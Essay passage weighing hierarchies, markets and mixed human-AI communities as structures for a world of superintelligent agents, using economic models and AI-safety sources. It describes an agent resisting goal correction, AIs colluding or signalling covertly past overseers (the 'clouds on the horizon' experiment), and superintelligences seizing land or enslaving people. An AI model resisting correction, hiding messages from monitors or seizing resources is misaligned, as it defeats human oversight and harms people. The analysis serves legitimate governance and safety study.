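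An error in the goal itself is more dangerous. If designers told the agent to maximise the weight of the harvest when they cared about nutrition, the agent could understand their complaint and still see no reason to change. Growing lighter but more nutritious crops would be a failure by its own standard, so it would have a reason to resist correction. A hierarchy secure against every rival could resist for as long as it lasted.

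However, conflict is an unreliable remedy. In the dispute over 100 units, the first agent wins 60 per cent of the time because it is stronger, whether or not its goal is better. The winner can also impose its own errors on the loser. Peaceful comparison is more useful, since groups that try different policies can learn from one another's results.

A hierarchy could keep some of this variety by letting its divisions follow different policies. It could also give a separate body the right to replace the agent at the top or change its goal. This would work only if the top agent could not remove that right, and it would give agents another position to try to seize. Even a small chance of correction makes a large difference over time. If the hierarchy had a 1 per cent chance each year of correcting an error that would otherwise last as long as the hierarchy, the error would have an even chance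 of being gone after about 69 years.

Communities can preserve errors too, since some conventions are hard to overturn, as Ashery and colleagues found in their experiments. But if members can leave and start a community with different rules, they can try an alternative without first defeating or persuading the majority.

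## Where would people stand under each structure?

People could do well or badly under a hierarchy, a market or a cooperative community. Their position depends mainly on whether the strongest agents want them to do well, need something they produce, or have reason to fear them. The structure also matters because it affects who can give the agents orders and whether people can seek help elsewhere. Researchers have tested a few of the technical ideas, but nobody has tested how people would fare among agents much more capable than themselves. The rest of the evidence consists of arguments, comparisons with animals and human governments, and one economic model without data.

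### A community that admits artificial members

Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* argues for a community that includes people and AIs. It is a chapter of Duettmann's *Gaming the Future* (2024), the updated version of a book she wrote with Christine Peterson and Mark Miller. Miller and Drexler had earlier proposed markets inside computers.

The book argues that civilisation is already a superintelligence, a system that solves problems far beyond any one person. Civilisation serves people fairly well because many of their dealings are voluntary, so each side takes part only if it expects to be better off by its own standards. The book therefore proposes extending the rules of voluntary cooperation to AIs, instead of building one very powerful AI and trying to give it the right goals. People have never agreed on ultimate values, and under these rules they would not need to. An AI that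 wanted more land or computing power could get it only by offering the owner something in return.

Separate institutions would keep each other in check, as under the US Constitution, which also limits officials' powers. The operating-system core seL4 applies a similar idea on a smaller scale. It gives each program access only to what its task requires, so an attacker who takes over one program does not get the rest. According to *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post about Foresight Institute's work, autonomous systems protected by seL4 withstood a challenge from DARPA, the US military's research agency. This is good evidence that designers can contain a hostile program, but a highly capable agent might instead persuade its owner to give it more access.

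Foresight Institute also notes that a small member has to respect other members' property because the rest could jointly resist it, but a member almost as strong as all the others together does not. An AI could become that strong by growing faster than everyone else. If it started with 1 per cent of all resources and doubled its holdings every year while everyone else's stayed the same, it would hold more than the rest combined after seven years.

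### What exchange did for orangutans

Critics reply that voluntary exchange has been good for people but has done little for orangutans. Orangutans are better than people at some things, such as moving through treetops, yet nobody pays them for it, and people have cleared much of their forest. A society can have property, contracts and courts and still take nearly everything from creatures that cannot use those institutions. People might be in the same position among superintelligent agents.

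Foresight Institute answers that no rules for voluntary dealings protected animals from people, whereas people can write such rules before more capable agents arrive. People can also understand an offer. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, rejects the common explanation that people don't trade with ants because ants have nothing of value that people couldn't just take. Ants can't negotiate or follow instructions, and people could do both with an AI.

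The chapter also appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two sides can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can produce 100 designs or 100 kilos of zinc in an hour, while a person can produce one kilo of zinc and almost no designs. The AI gives up one design for each kilo of zinc it makes, so it gains by buying a kilo from the person for half a design.

But Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* notes that comparative advantage does not determine how the two sides divide the gains from trade. If a machine can do an hour of a person's work for $1, nobody has to pay the person more than $1. A person who needs $3 an hour to live could not survive on that wage, even though both sides gained from every trade. The AI might also get more from the person's land by covering it with machines than by buying what the person produced there. Then it would gain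 most by taking the land, and only law or force could stop it.

Voluntary trades can also harm people who misjudge them. An AI that understood a person's weaknesses could offer deals that the person would accept and later regret. To block such deals, the rules' designers would have to know which trades are good for people. Working that out is a large part of giving an AI the right goals, the problem the proposal was meant to avoid.

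### Laws that protect only AIs

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the property rights and courts a society of AIs might need would not also protect humans, though some people hope they would. Two AIs could agree to leave each other's belongings alone without agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to people. If one then took something from a person, the other would not necessarily see this as theft, just as people don't consider it theft when a farmer takes eggs from his own hens.

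AIs could also build trust in ways that exclude people, such as inspecting each other's minds or jointly building a successor. A person invited to help design one probably could not tell an honest design from a trap.

The supplement illustrates the problem with an imaginary city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the important decisions. The mice choose by running across options on a board, and the human residents are supposed to obey. It is easy to predict that the humans would eventually hold nearly all the power, even though it is hard to say how or when the arrangement would end.

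Both comparisons leave out the possibility that AIs might not draw the line between themselves and people. An AI that expected stronger ones to appear would have some reason to support laws that protect the weak, because it could soon be weak itself. But it might prefer a law that protected only minds that could prove they were trustworthy, which could still exclude people.

The mice in the story also had no influence over what their human neighbours wanted, whereas developers have some influence over an AI's goals. If developers managed to create AIs that cared about people's rights, the laws might last, but people would then be relying on the AIs' goals.

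In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that giving AIs legal rights could protect people. Under present law, they argue, people and AIs with different goals face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disabling the other even though the conflict would badly harm both. If AIs could make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can, the two sides could make many small deals, and both would lose the benefits of those deals by fighting.

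This proposal is most convincing for AIs of roughly human ability, which are the ones Salib and Goldstein describe. A much stronger AI would keep making deals with people only as long as the deals were worth more to it than what it could seize.

### A superintelligence that takes what it wants

Thompson (2025) models this choice in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*. The model's superintelligence places no value on human welfare. It wants zinc to make paperclips, and it can either buy the zinc from the people who own it or steal it. It buys the zinc if a government can punish theft and people lose less by punishing theft than by tolerating it. Thompson then considers three cases in which nobody can punish theft.

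In the first of these, several equally strong superintelligences each control an area, and people can move some of their production to a rival's area. The local superintelligence could take everything, which would bring it *S* now and only *s* in each later round, because production would have moved away. Or it could take a moderate amount, *T*, in every round and leave people enough to make them stay. If δ is again how much the next round counts relative to the present one, restraint pays when

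*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*)

With *S* = 10, *T* = 4 and *s* = 2, the next round has to count for at least 75 per cent as much as the present one.

Next, Thompson considers a single ruler whom nobody can escape. The condition stays the same, but *s* is low for a different reason. People who have lost everything stop producing much because they expect to lose it again. A patient ruler therefore taxes people but leaves them enough to keep working. This idea comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting claim on a country's output has an interest in its prosperity. The ruler might even commit to a fixed tax so that people produce more.

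In the final case, the superintelligence has no long-term stake and only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing just enough to live on, so there is little to steal. If the superintelligence wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance and wait for people to make it. Let *E* be the value of this trade to the superintelligence, *I* the value of ignoring people, and β the weight it gives a payoff after the wait relative to one now. It pays in advance if β*E* ≥ *I*. With *E* = 5 and *I* = 4, β has to be at least 0.8. Thompson adapted this case from Peter Leeson's research on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

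| Situation | If the superintelligence is patient enough | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| A government can punish theft | It buys zinc | It buys zinc |
| People can move to a rival | It takes part of their output every round | It takes everything once; people move some production to a rival that takes less |
| One ruler and no escape | It taxes people every round | It takes everything, then whatever little they still produce |
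| One chance to take | It pays in advance | It ignores people, who produce only enough to live on |

### What the model takes for granted

The equations do not establish Thompson's claim that people become worse off from each case to the next. People get the same payoff in the model under a patient superintelligence with rivals as under a patient single ruler. The single ruler is clearly worse only if it is impatient, because people then have nowhere to go. In the last case, people who receive payment in advance get the highest payoff in the model, the same as when a government protects them.

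The order could still be right for reasons outside the equations. Competition between rivals might reduce the amount each one takes, whereas a single ruler could raise its tax. Thompson fixes the moderate amount *T* from the start, so these effects cannot appear in the model.

The results depend most on the assumption that people produce something the superintelligence could not get as easily without them. Thompson defends this assumption by comparative advantage, since a superintelligence might have better uses for its computing power than making zinc. But suppose machines on the seized land could produce 4 a round, as much as the tax brings in. The threshold then rises to (10 − 4)/(10 − 4) = 1, so any superintelligence that values the future even slightly less than the present would seize the land. If the machines could produce more than 4, a more patient superintelligence would have even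 more reason to seize it.

Thompson also expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can keep backups and has no natural lifespan. But a long-lived agent can still have good reason to hurry. If it could double its resources every round by investing, a unit of zinc now would be worth two in the next round, so it would act as if δ were 0.5, below the threshold of 0.75.

In the last case, the superintelligence can steal from people, trade with them or ignore them, but it cannot force them to work. Thompson discusses slavery only for a ruler with a lasting stake, and argues that such a ruler would give its slaves food, education and medical care if this raised their output. People would survive, but possibly as slaves, so the model's standard for avoiding catastrophe is very low.

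Having many superintelligences could leave people better or worse off. Superintelligences that each securely control an area have a reason to protect what people there will produce later, as long as they don't collude. But if each has only a weak claim to people's property, it may prefer to take what it can before another does. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three failures at once: people cannot punish the superintelligence, they cannot leave, and it is impatient. These failures may well occur together, because an AI strong enough to ignore a government might also be strong enough to stop people from leaving.

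### One place to give orders

A hierarchy lets the people who control the top change the goal of thousands of agents with one instruction and stop them all from one place. But an attacker who took over the top would control the same agents, and so would a top agent that stopped obeying the people in charge.

The hierarchy would also give great power to whoever commanded it. Human rulers depend on soldiers and officials who may refuse orders. Suppose someone trying to seize power illegally needs the help of 100 officials, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of agreeing. The chance that all of them agree is 0.6 per cent. If 100 copies of one agent replaced the officials and all responded identically, the chance would be 95 per cent. Developers could also use this similarity to protect people, because if the agent reliably refused illegal orders, every copy would refuse them.

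In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes a world where a few superintelligent systems control the robot armies and the information people see. He favours democratic procedures for deciding these systems' values, and international agreements that inspectors could enforce by checking hardware. He thinks humanity has roughly a 25 to 30 per cent chance of achieving this.

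*Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that competition for such a powerful post would favour ruthless people, and that their values could become permanent. Building the hierarchy could itself be dangerous, because a state with nuclear weapons might attack if it believed, even mistakenly, that a rival's AI was about to take over the world.

The post also lists dangers of spreading power over many groups. More groups could use AI to make biological weapons, any of them might try to take over, and all of them could get stuck in situations that none can improve alone. One reader observed that having several AIs raises both the chance that at least one is on people's side and the chance that at least one is not. If each of five AIs independently had a 70 per cent chance of sharing people's goals, there would be a 99.8 per cent chance that at least one did and an 83 per cent chance that at least one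 did not. Five AIs would be safer than one only if the friendly ones could stop a hostile one before it did irreparable harm.

A community also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. Suppose one agent collects records for a loan applicant, another estimates the risk and a third refuses the loan, but the records belong to someone else with the same name. Each agent may have done its agreed part, and none has the authority to correct the others. In a hierarchy, the applicant could at least complain to whoever directs all three.

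### Roles that check one another

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) proposes a way to make responsibility clearer without putting one agent in charge. Developers now shape many models by having people rate their answers. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child and doubt it can work for billions of agents. They suggest relying instead on institutions with defined roles, an approach they call institutional alignment. A court, for example, can function no matter who serves as judge or lawyer, because everyone knows what each role requires.

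Governments would run AIs with explicit values, such as fairness or openness, to check other AIs. A labour department's AI might look for discrimination in a company's hiring program, and a court's AI might check whether the government's own risk assessments are constitutional. Companies' AIs would also check the government's, and people would hold some of the roles throughout.

Nobody has tested this proposal as a whole. The experiments that Evans and colleagues describe were on single reasoning models, which often write out something like a debate between several points of view. Strengthening this tendency made the models more accurate on hard problems. This is evidence about how a model solves a problem, but it is little evidence about whether separate agents with different goals would restrain one another.

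The comparison with human institutions is weakest when copies of one model serve as judge, lawyer and jury, because they share the same flaws. The agents might also communicate in ways that people don't notice. Foresight Institute describes an experiment in which an AI knew secret bad news about Microsoft and was allowed to discuss the weather. When asked about investing in the company, it mentioned clouds on the horizon, and a second AI recognised the warning. Overseers would have to give the roles to models with different origins and limit what they could send each other.

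The rules would also have to protect people when agents outnumber them. Evans and colleagues expect eight billion people to eventually interact with trillions of agents. If every person and agent had one vote, people would have only 0.8 per cent of the votes in a community with a trillion agents, and any agent that could copy itself could increase its share. People could have a separate vote with the power to block decisions, but they would still need some way to enforce the result.

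### Good and bad forms of each structure

In *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* (February 2026), Inoue uses Aristotle's classification of governments to compare three possible futures: a singleton, a multipolar world of competing AI powers, and an "ecosystem" in which many AIs, people and companies depend on one another. Aristotle classified governments by how many people rule and whether they govern for the common good or for themselves.

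| Future | Who rules? | If it serves the common good | If it serves the rulers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton | One | Monarchy or a philosopher king | Tyranny, possibly human extinction |
| Multipolar | A few | Aristocracy | Oligarchy |
| Ecosystem | Many | Polity (constitutional rule by the many) | Mob rule |

Under a singleton, how people fare depends on whether its designers gave it goals compatible with human welfare. Inoue considers the good multipolar form highly improbable because competing powers would need unprecedented international coordination. The ecosystem needs a way to combine its members' different wishes. Without one, its members might exhaust shared resources, or an error in one AI might spread to the rest.

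Inoue finds the ecosystem the most promising of the three, arguing that AIs would want to preserve a network on which their own goals depended. This is an argument about incentives, since Inoue describes all three futures as thought experiments that can't be checked against evidence. It also assumes that AIs would need people as well as people needing AIs. AIs might depend only on one another, which would give them a reason to preserve the network but not people's place in it. Natural ecosystems, which Inoue cites as a model of robustness, often survive the loss of individual species.
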